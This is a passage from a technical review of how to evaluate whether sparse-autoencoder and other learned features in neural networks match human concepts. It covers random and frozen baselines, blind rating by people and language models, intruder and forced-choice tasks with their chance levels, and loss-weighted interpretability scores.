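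*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) offers some evidence that the choice of method matters for language too. It looks for features directly in the dimensions of three language models, without an SAE. Trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and random versions of the same models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. An unsupervised search found one candidate feature in 600 attempts across the three random models, and it was incoherent (its tokens included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo"). The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings, which survive the random layers. Its method and networks differ from those of Heap and colleagues, so this isn't a direct test of their result, but it shows that random language models don't match trained ones on every measure.

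### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked a different question. They kept the trained network and tested whether the SAE needs to learn anything. Their main experiments used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three frozen baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change.
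- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at or above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The baselines scored close to the ordinary SAEs on three standard tests. On interpretability, measured by GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a detection test, the baselines scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAEs 0.90. On sparse probing, which measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment or profession, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. An edit succeeds if it changes one fact and leaves others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while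 still saying that Parisians speak French.

These headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each test. The results for BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, show how much the baselines differed. The table includes the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if a reconstruction is no better than the average activation and 1 if it is perfect.

| SAE | FVE | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
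|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on FVE. But training the whole SAE improves these scores by surprisingly little.

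Which part is frozen also matters, because an interpretability label describes when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. When the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, the encoder can still learn freely, so it isn't so surprising that people and models can interpret those latents. Freezing the encoder is the stricter test, and only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 in that case. Even those latents were responding to the activations of a trained network.

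Latents in the soft-frozen decoder could move a long way towards real features. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the starting directions, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly.

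This freedom doesn't explain the whole result, though. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, the highest similarity a latent could reach this way fell to about 0.31, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

Retraining an SAE from a different random starting point also shows how much it depends on that starting point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The stable latents contributed much more to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of words, and 39% of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for the stable latents. Stability is good evidence that a latent isn't an accident of SAE training,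 but regularities in the text could also make a latent stable, so this test needs an untrained baseline as well.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, with the correct number of latents and sparsity, and checked how many of the original directions each one recovered.

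When every feature was equally common, the TopK type, which allows a fixed number of latents to be active at a time, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although their FVE was about 0.67. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types then reached an FVE of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. On SynthSAEBench, which uses artificial features that tend to occur together, TopK again did best. But its advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one.

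An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features, especially the rare ones. Even if people could name every latent it found, they would know little about the features it missed. However, artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways. To address this, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) builds a small language model whose neurons are specialised enough to serve as an answer key. A transcoder, which learns how a layer turns its inputs into outputs, recovered the directions of these neurons much better than an SAE did.

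### Random latents matched on frequency and strength

Switching off any highly active latent changes a network's output, so a large change is weak evidence by itself that the network uses that latent. The appropriate baseline is the effect of switching off random latents from the same SAE that are active about as often and as strongly.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows how much a random baseline can change the conclusions about a small network that forecasts how volatile the market expects a stock fund to be. A standard analysis found five families of concepts that were stable across training runs, including interest rates and the current price. Only one family, the distance between an option's strike price and the market price, had an unusually large effect compared with matched random latents. Its effect was about 4.5 times the baseline. Probes could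 recover several of the other concepts from the SAE, but there was no sign that the network relied on them more than on random latents.

The same kind of baseline can also support a claim. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared each single-token latent with five random latents of similar strength, at the same positions in the text. Removing the single-token latents damaged the model's predictions more than removing the random ones, even among the weakest quarter of latents. This network therefore seems to use its single-token latents, though they may tell us little about abstract concepts.

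Matching must also cover where and how researchers measure the effect. They usually switch a latent off at the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the SAE (Noël, 2026, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*). Among six SAEs trained from the same starting point, any two shared the token for only 14% of latents. When Noël measured all six at the same tokens, much of the apparent difference in a latent's importance disappeared. Dividing the effect by the size of the change researchers made can even reverse the result of a comparison.

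### How to read a tie

Defenders of SAEs can reply that when a trained network scores the same as a random one, the problem may be the metric rather than the features. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both accept this, and neither claims that SAEs find nothing real in trained networks.

Klotz and colleagues provide good evidence for the reply. They compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using an image model, and found that whether the baselines tied with the trained SAEs depended on the metric. Scores based on human annotations, or on how latents responded to edited photographs, were clearly lower for both baselines. Two other scores, meant to measure whether latents respond to a single concept, hardly differed, and one measure was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

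But the reply also undermines earlier claims of success. If an interpretability metric gives trained and random networks similar scores, high scores on it were never good evidence that training had produced human concepts. A tie counts against the features only if the metric has already separated networks known to have the relevant concepts from networks known to lack them. Suppose a metric reliably fell when researchers randomised networks known to track the position of chess pieces. If a new chess network then scored the same as its own untrained copy, that would be a reason to doubt that it tracks the pieces.

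Even with a perfectly sensitive metric, comparing a trained network with these baselines would not directly test the shared-concept hypothesis. An untrained network has learned no concepts, while the hypothesis is false if a trained network has learned mostly non-human ones. These two kinds of network could get very different scores. Suppose that people can name 90% of the latents in a trained network and 90% in a random one, but would be able to name only 50% in a network with non-human concepts. The trained network would then score no better than its baseline, even though its score is evidence for shared concepts. If people could instead name 50% of the latents in the random network and 90% in the non-human one, the trained network would score well above its baseline, but this would not be evidence for shared concepts.

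## Blind rating by people and by models

A baseline is useful only if raters judge it by the same standards as the trained network. Raters who know where a feature came from may look harder for patterns in the trained network's features, or judge unclear ones more generously. Blind rating prevents this by hiding the source of each feature, much as a drug trial hides who received the placebo.

However, blinding doesn't stop raters from seeing patterns in random material or from passing a test without understanding the feature. Researchers have to address those problems through their choice of task and baseline.

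### What to hide and from whom

Three people, or models doing their jobs, can bias a rating study:

- The label writer shouldn't know whether a feature comes from the trained network or a baseline, or whether it is a latent, a neuron or a random direction. The label writer also shouldn't see the examples that others will use to test the label.
- The rater shouldn't know the network or the method either. A rater who judges labels shouldn't know who wrote them, and a rater who has to recognise patterns without words shouldn't see a label at all.
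- The analyst should see the conditions only as "A" and "B" until the rules for excluding features and participants are final. Otherwise the analyst can drift towards rules that favour the expected result.

Label writers and raters shouldn't know the hypothesis. The analyst usually does, often because they designed the study, so coded conditions are the main protection against bias during analysis.

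Raters can also sometimes tell a feature's source from the feature itself. A rater who has seen a few of the single-word latents from Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network could learn to recognise them. Even if researchers don't show raters these latents' meaningless output effects, raters can still see that each latent responds to a single word.

### Patterns in random sentences

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how often people find patterns in randomly chosen sentences. They used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They then made sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those that most activated a random direction, and some contained random sentences. Two annotators looked at each set without knowing whether its sentences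 were random.

| Type of set | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the patterns the annotators found in the top sentences were clearly real. But at least one annotator also found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and a study with only one annotator per set would have found patterns in about a third of them. One of the six annotators recorded about 0.6 patterns per set and another 1.6, although they didn't all see the same sets.

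The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

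Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so those at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other, and each dataset occupies its own region. The annotators were therefore often right about what the sentences had in common but learned little about the neuron. Blinding can't reveal this error, so researchers have to repeat the test on different kinds of text.

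### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric breaks a rater's overall impression into separate scores. In the one that Bricken and colleagues used, the rater first forms an interpretation of the feature and then awards points:

- 0 to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- 0 to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it
- 0 to 3 for how well the feature's effects on the output fit it
- 0 or 1 for whether any effects that don't fit differ clearly in size from those that do
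- 0 to 3 for how specific the interpretation is

The maximum is 14, because a feature with a perfect score for its effects can't earn the extra point.

To avoid judging features only on their strongest examples, the researchers divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals. One author, blind to whether each feature was a latent or a neuron, separately scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he typically couldn't form any hypothesis about what a neuron represented.

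A gap this large is unlikely to come from generous marking alone. But the only rater had helped write the rubric, and nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed with him. He may also have been able to tell latents from neurons, since neurons often respond to many unrelated things. The comparison shows that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but not whether training made them so, because both came from a trained network.

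### Finding the intruder

Rubric scores depend on how strict the rater is. An intruder task, in which raters pick out the item that doesn't belong, reduces this problem by giving each question a right answer. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which sort the words in a large collection of documents into themes. They took the five most probable words in a topic and added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare. Most people can find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they have to guess and will be right about one time in six.

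Eight crowd workers answered each question, and a topic's score was the share of them who picked the intruder. Of the three types of topic model in the study, the one that was generally best at predicting the words in new documents got the lowest scores from people, so better prediction didn't bring more human-like categories. But Chang and colleagues point out that the topics in this model are correlated, so an intruder may come from a closely related topic and be harder to spot. Because scores depend on where the intruders come from as well as on the feature, a fair comparison between a trained network and a baseline should draw intruders for both from the same pool of text.

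Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to latents, using passages of 32 tokens in place of words. Four passages activate the latent at about the same strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. They highlighted the active tokens in the other four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. They did the rating themselves, with the latents in mixed order and without knowing how strong the activations were.

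Their accuracy averaged 65% across 56 latents but varied widely. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. On the strongest examples, their accuracy averaged 78%.

All 56 latents came from a trained network, so we can't tell from this study how much of that accuracy depends on the network's training. The highlighting may also have helped, because a rater can pick a passage whose highlighted words look arbitrary without recognising what the other four have in common. Raters who design a test also know better than most people what its answers tend to look like.

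In another version, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so more or less strongly than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, found a weak example among four strong ones up to 51% of the time. Its accuracy at finding a strong example among four weak ones fell as low as 13%, below the 20% expected by chance. Strong and weak examples of a latent can therefore look quite different, and a rater with no useful information doesn't always score at chance level.

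### Choosing between two images

In a two-way forced choice, the rater sees examples for a feature and decides which of two new images also activates it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this task to study the image classifier Inception V1. One side of the screen showed up to nine images that strongly activated a feature, and the other side showed up to nine that barely activated it. Participants then chose between two photographs in the middle.

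Participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, which a computer generates to activate the feature as strongly as possible. The researchers wanted to measure the best that people could do, so they took one of the two photographs from the top of the feature's range and the other from the bottom. The scores therefore provide little information about the middle of the range.

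Experience with neural networks made no significant difference to raters' accuracy. Researchers may therefore lose little by recruiting raters from outside the field, at least on images, although the comparison involved only 23 people.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine models, with 80 features from each. Features were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data. Such comparisons are fair only if guessing produces the same score for every model.

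### When chance is not 50%

Participants can sometimes solve a forced choice by elimination. If the images that barely activate a feature include corn, and one of the two options shows corn, participants can choose the other option without knowing what the feature responds to.

In their 2026 study of image models, Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of each feature's ranking. These reveal little or nothing about the feature, so anyone relying on them should have scored 50%.

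| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Participants in the control | 62 | 46 |
| Trials in the control | 2,480 | 1,840 |

Both control scores were significantly above 50%. Subtracting them from the published scores reverses the ranking, putting ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its control score and ResNet-50 only 23.

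However, the reversal depends on subtracting each model's baseline, and a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4, so both achieved about 57% of their possible gain. It is safest to conclude that ResNet-50's published lead disappears and that there is little evidence of a lead for ViT-B/32.

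Borowski and colleagues had also checked the chance level by removing all the example images, and accuracy was close to 50%. But this also removed the images that people use to eliminate an answer, whereas a good control removes only the information about the feature.

Another approach is to make elimination harder. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared neurons with directions found by another dictionary method, using 481 participants recruited online. In the original task, participants scored 78.8% for ResNet-50's neurons and 83.5% for its directions. The researchers then matched the subjects of the two sets of examples, so that if one set showed fish, the other did too. Scores were then 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for directions, and the gap grew from about 5 points to 9.

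The researchers thought they had only partly removed the shortcut. Still, many outside raters preferred learned directions to neurons, as Bricken and colleagues' single rater had done with a language model. This makes it less likely that his result came only from an insider's bias.

### Pointing and describing

In the main experiment by Colin and colleagues (2026), participants first saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active in them. They then clicked on the feature's location or described it in writing. They could not answer by elimination because there was no second image to rule out.

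The researchers tested six vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train for a wide range of uses. To make the comparison fair, they trained an SAE on each network and used the same 559 photographs for all six. For each photograph, they tested the three latents that contributed most to the network's classification.

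They scored each click by how active the feature was at that point. Let p be the share of the image where the feature is less active than at the click, and m the share where it is less active than its average. Then:

score = p ÷ 2m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a point of average activity scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, but random clicks average 0.5 only when m is 0.5. If the feature is concentrated in a small area and m is 0.7, random clicks average 0.40. This puts models with concentrated features at a disadvantage, yet those models did best, so it doesn't explain the ranking. People may also click on the main object whatever the feature is, and only a control with uninformative examples would show how much that raises scores.

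Descriptions received scores for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the images, as measured by a model that compares text with pictures. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. About 440 people took part, and 377 passed preset checks, such as answering all four attention questions correctly. They gave about 13,400 responses.

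| Model | Location score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of interpretability. The plausibility scores are close together, but the usable range is narrow because even mismatched descriptions and images score 0.19 on average. CLIP judged plausibility and was also one of the models tested, which could have favoured it, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other judges. Among the models of the same size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last.

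Capability didn't predict interpretability. For example, accuracy at classifying photographs had a correlation of −0.48 with location scores, and skill at dividing a picture into objects had a correlation of −0.77 with plausibility. Neither is statistically significant, because with only six models a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in magnitude. The study is good evidence that features don't automatically become easier to interpret as models improve, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off between capability and interpretability.

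Two other properties did correlate with interpretability. One was how concentrated a feature's activity was, which had a correlation of 0.91 with location scores. The other was how well the model's broad groupings matched human judgements of similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, this match had a correlation of 0.84 with location scores. The second correlation bears more directly on the shared-concept hypothesis because it suggests that people find features easier to interpret in networks that group things as people do. But the researchers tested many properties on the same six models, so one or two strong correlations could be due to chance.

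Participants' confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement, so asking people how sure they are cannot replace testing them.

### Combining raters who make mistakes

Raters also make simple mistakes, which distort results most when a concept is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked crowd workers whether photographs contained things such as lizards, and about 13% of the answers were wrong. If 10 photographs in 1,000 show a lizard, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them but also wrongly mark about 129 of the others.

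Asking several workers about each photograph helps if researchers combine the answers carefully. If each worker independently makes an error 13% of the time, then:

odds that a lizard is present = odds beforehand × (0.87 ÷ 0.13)^(yes answers − no answers)

If 1% of photographs show lizards and all three workers say yes, the probability of a lizard is about 75%. If two say yes and one says no, it is only about 6%. A majority vote would record a lizard in both cases.

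The researchers developed this method so that raters could judge a label on inputs from the whole range, not just the strongest examples. Having three workers check every photograph would cost about $600 per label, so the researchers mainly show them the photographs most likely to affect the result, then correct for that selection. A later version, *Beyond Top Activations* by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, estimates that the two techniques together reduce costs about 40-fold.

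The calculation assumes that the workers' errors are independent. If a photograph contains a toy that looks like a lizard, all three may make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

### Language models as raters

Human ratings are expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the cost of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's experiments at $12,000 and proposes using a model in place of the participants.

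Language models are good substitutes for human raters in some respects. On Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84. Two people who rated a smaller set of 40 latents correlated with each other at 0.87. A model can also answer each question in a fresh conversation, so it can't learn a latent's pattern during the test as a person can. Giving a model the same task as people also works better than using label-based scores such as fuzzing and detection, which correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.69 and only 0.50, respectively.

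These correlations make language models useful for rating thousands of latents, but they don't show that the models are unbiased. A correlation measures whether two raters put latents in a similar order, so it would stay the same if one of them scored every latent 20 points too high. The latents also all came from a trained network, so the result doesn't show whether people and models agree about latents from a network with random weights.

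If a latent follows a consistent rule that matches no human concept, people and models may both miss the rule and give the latent a low score. Their ratings would agree, but would not distinguish it from a latent that responds to noise.

Scores from the four larger language models in the study correlated more with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with people's scores (0.77 to 0.84). Noise in the human scores is a simpler explanation for this gap than biases shared by the models. Each human score came from only 10 to 20 questions per latent, compared with 100 for the models, which would lower the correlations with people even if the models shared no biases. A better test for shared biases would give people and models the same sets of random passages and compare how often each reports a pattern. Until someone has done this, a panel of several language models shouldn't count as several independent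 raters.

Researchers can still use models for most of the ratings if people rate a random sample of features from every condition. They mainly need to check whether people's and models' ratings show the same difference between the trained network and the baseline. If the difference is larger in a model's ratings, that model's ratings of the remaining features will exaggerate the effect of training.

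### Designing a blind comparison

A blind comparison should mix features from the trained network with features from the baselines, in random order and in the same format. Every rater should see some of each. A rater who finds patterns everywhere will then raise the scores for both, and the difference between them will be less affected. Some questions should use random passages, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, to measure how often each rater finds a pattern where there is none.

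The examples should cover the whole range of activation and come from several datasets. Because weak examples are harder to rate, the network and the baseline must have the same mix of strong and weak ones. Reporting scores separately for each part of the range also helps, since two sets of features might be equally recognisable at their strongest but only one might remain so at lower levels.

Researchers should measure the chance level separately for each network, since it differed by more than 6 points between the two networks in Colin and colleagues' control. The control questions should look exactly like the real ones, so that raters approach both the same way.

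Raters should come from outside the team. Members of the public can rate most features, but some features need specialists. For example, few people would recognise base64 that encodes plain text, so a study of such features should recruit programmers who have no stake in the result.

After the rating is finished, researchers should check whether the blinding worked by showing raters some of the features again and asking which network each came from. Asking earlier would reveal what the study is about. If half the features come from each network, 200 independent guesses should be right about 50% of the time, and chance alone would rarely take the figure outside 43% to 57%.

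A higher figure doesn't always mean that the blinding failed. Raters may assume that the clearer features come from the trained network, and they may be right. Similarly, patients in a drug trial can guess their treatment because the drug has made them better. To separate the two explanations, researchers can compare features that received the same score. If raters can still tell which network these came from, something other than clarity is revealing the source, such as a large number of single-word latents. The researchers then have to remove that clue, or match the two groups on it, and collect new ratings.

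## Weighting features by their effect on the loss

A study that finds 80% of a network's latents interpretable counts every latent equally. A latent that the network relies on in most sentences adds no more to that figure than one that hardly affects its output. If most of the interpretable latents are unimportant, much of what the network computes may still match no human concept.

Researchers can correct for this by weighting each latent by its effect on the network's loss. A language model's loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 3.0 nats if the model gave it 5%.

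### Selective neurons that hardly mattered

The worry is older than SAEs. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether the neurons that researchers like to interpret are also the ones that image classifiers depend on. They scored each neuron's selectivity for a single class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all the others. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then removed neurons and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. Selectivity was a poor predictor of this drop, so an easily interpreted "cat neuron" was typically no more important than a neuron that was hard to interpret.

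This counts against the strong claim, described earlier, that the damage should grow with a neuron's selectivity. But removing neurons can understate their importance, because other neurons may carry the same information and compensate. Overall accuracy can also hide serious damage to one class. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a neuron that mattered only for cats could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then got every cat wrong. Both problems also apply to latents.

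### Loss recovered

Before weighting individual latents, researchers need to know how much of a layer's work the whole SAE captures. They run the network three times on the same text: once normally, once with the layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and once with the activations set to zero. Then:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L_normal)

The result is 100% if the reconstruction does as well as the original activations and 0% if it does no better than deleting them. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 latents that they studied in detail. The increase in loss from using the reconstruction was therefore 21% of the increase from deleting the activations.

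Loss recovered depends heavily on how much deletion raises the loss. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and deleting this stream leaves the model with almost nothing to work from. Suppose a model's normal loss is 3.2 nats, deleting the stream raises it to 11, and an SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.7. Loss recovered is then (11 − 3.7) ÷ (11 − 3.2), or about 94%. But the extra 0.5 nats means the probability of the right token has typically fallen by 39%, a large decline for a language model.

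*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a more intuitive measure, comparing a model that has an SAE inserted with earlier versions of the same model saved during training. With one SAE in its residual stream, Pythia 160M, a small language model, performed about as well as a version that had seen only 10% of the training data. Studies should therefore report all three losses, so that readers can see the absolute increase in loss as well as the percentage.

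High loss recovered only sets a limit on how much of the layer the latents could explain. It doesn't show that the latents are meaningful, since SAEs with frozen random parts can also reconstruct activations fairly well.

### The weighted average

Let wᵢ be the increase in loss when researchers remove latent i from the reconstruction, and let sᵢ be the latent's interpretability score. Then:

loss-weighted interpretability = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

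The score can be a yes or no, or a measure such as accuracy on the intruder task. Accuracy needs rescaling, because guessing alone gives 20%. With the formula (accuracy − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, the expected score for a latent that nobody understands is 0 instead of 0.2, and an accuracy of 65% becomes a score of 0.56.

In an invented example, people can interpret 800 of an SAE's 1,000 latents:

| Latents | Number | Share of the total effect, each | Share of the total effect, together |
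|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 800 | 0.05% | 40% |
| Not interpretable | 200 | 0.3% | 60% |

The SAE is 80% interpretable by count, but 40% interpretable when its latents are weighted by their effect on the loss. If it recovers only 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, the interpretable latents account for 0.40 × 0.79, or about 32%, of that contribution. The uninterpretable latents account for 47%, and the SAE does not recover the remaining 21%.

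Nobody has rated the missing part, so we can't assume that it is uninterpretable. If all of it matched human concepts, the total would be 53%. The total in this example is therefore between 32% and 53%, and a better SAE would narrow the range.

Weighting can also raise the score. If each of the 200 uninterpretable latents accounted for only 0.01% of the effect, the weighted score would be 98%. Without measuring the weights, we can't tell whether weighting will raise or lower the score.

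### Why the weights are hard to measure

The formula treats each latent's effect as separate, but latents interact. Suppose two latents both indicate that a text is in French and the network needs only one of them. Removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged, so both get a weight of zero, even if removing both would raise the loss by 0.1 nats. If instead the two latents help only in combination, removing either one raises the loss by the full 0.1 nats, and the sum includes the same effect twice.

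The Shapley value from game theory is a standard remedy. To compute it, researchers add the latents back one at a time, record how much each one lowers the loss, and average over all possible orders. This gives each French latent 0.05 nats in both cases, and the values always add up to the total. With thousands of latents, there are far too many orders to try, so researchers would have to sample them.

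A cheaper version needs only two groups, the interpretable latents (I) and the rest (R). If v is the loss recovered when the SAE uses only the latents in brackets, then:

contribution of I = ½ × [v(I) + v(I and R) − v(R)]

Suppose that all the latents together recover 79%, the interpretable ones alone recover 20%, and the rest alone recover 45%. The interpretable latents then contribute ½ × (20 + 79 − 45) = 27 percentage points and the rest contribute 52, so the SAE is 27/79 = 34% interpretable by this measure. (If the SAE's fixed offset recovers something alone, researchers should subtract that first.) The method requires a cut-off between interpretable and uninterpretable latents, which researchers should choose before they see the losses. It also puts the network into states that never occur in normal use, so some of the increase in loss may come from those unfamiliar states rather than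 from missing information.

When latents have small effects, removing some of them will lower the loss slightly by chance in any sample of text, giving them negative weights. Setting these weights to zero biases the total upward. If 10,000 latents have no real effect and each measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ, setting the negative values to zero gives the latents an average weight of about 0.4σ. Together they would add about 4,000σ to the total, which could be much larger than the real effects. It is better to keep the negative values and measure on more text.

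Rare latents are a more serious difficulty, because a weight combines two different things:

weight ≈ how often the latent is active × the increase in loss when it is active

Arabic makes up about 0.13% of the text that Bricken and colleagues used. If removing an Arabic latent raised the loss by 1 nat on every Arabic token, the model's probability for the right token in Arabic text would typically fall by 63%, but the average loss over all text would rise by only 0.0013 nats. A latent whose removal raised the loss by 0.01 nats on a fifth of all tokens would get a larger weight, 0.002.

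This matters when monitoring a model for deception or harm, because the relevant latents may be active on very few tokens. The weights also depend on the choice of text, and using an Arabic newspaper would reverse the ranking in this example. Studies should therefore report a latent's frequency separately from its effect when active, and calculate the weighted score on several kinds of text.

Finally, the percentage of the loss that a set of features recovers can differ from the percentage of the network's concepts that it includes. With 131,072 latents and a weaker penalty on activity, Bricken and colleagues recovered 94.5% of the loss. This dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smaller one, and recovered about three-quarters of what the smaller one had missed. They expect each further step towards 100% to need more features than the last. If so, the final 5% could contain more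 features than the first 95%. The shared-concept hypothesis is about how many of a network's categories match ours, so a study needs a count of matches as well as a weighted score.

### Rewriting a layer from its labels

Even a well-measured weight overstates how much a label explains. When researchers remove a latent, they remove all of its activity, including activity that the label doesn't describe. For example, most of the tokens that activate the Arabic latent at its weakest level aren't Arabic, but the weighted average still counts their effect toward the label "Arabic".

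A stricter test replaces each latent's true activations in the network with activations predicted from its label. As in simulation scoring, a language model makes the predictions. If the network still works, the labels contain enough information for it to work. Bricken and colleagues suggested this test in 2023 but thought it would be very expensive. They estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on a single 4,096-token passage would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

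Paulo and Belrose published a smaller version of the test in January 2025. They trained a transcoder to imitate one block of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. It had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on any token. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for every latent.
2. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, saw a label and a passage and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token fitted the label. The researchers averaged the possible ratings according to the probability that Llama gave each one.
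3. They rescaled the ratings so that each latent's predicted strengths followed the same distribution as its true strengths, and kept the 32 largest.
4. They put these predictions into the network and measured its loss.

With 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions.

Replacing all the latents with predictions raised the loss to that of a version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of the data. Setting the block's output to zero raised it about as much. A predictor that ignored the labels and predicted that every latent was inactive would therefore have done almost as well. When the researchers replaced only some of the latents, starting with the best-labelled ones did slightly better than deleting the same share of the transcoder, and choosing them at random did worse.

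The main reason is that each token has so many inactive latents. Specificity is the share of inactive latents that the predictor correctly labels inactive. On any token, 32,736 of the 32,768 latents are inactive, so a predictor with 99% specificity would wrongly label about 327 of them active. It would correctly label at most 32 latents active, so fewer than one in ten of those it labeled active would actually be active. Just to get as many real activations as false ones, it would need a specificity of 99.9%.

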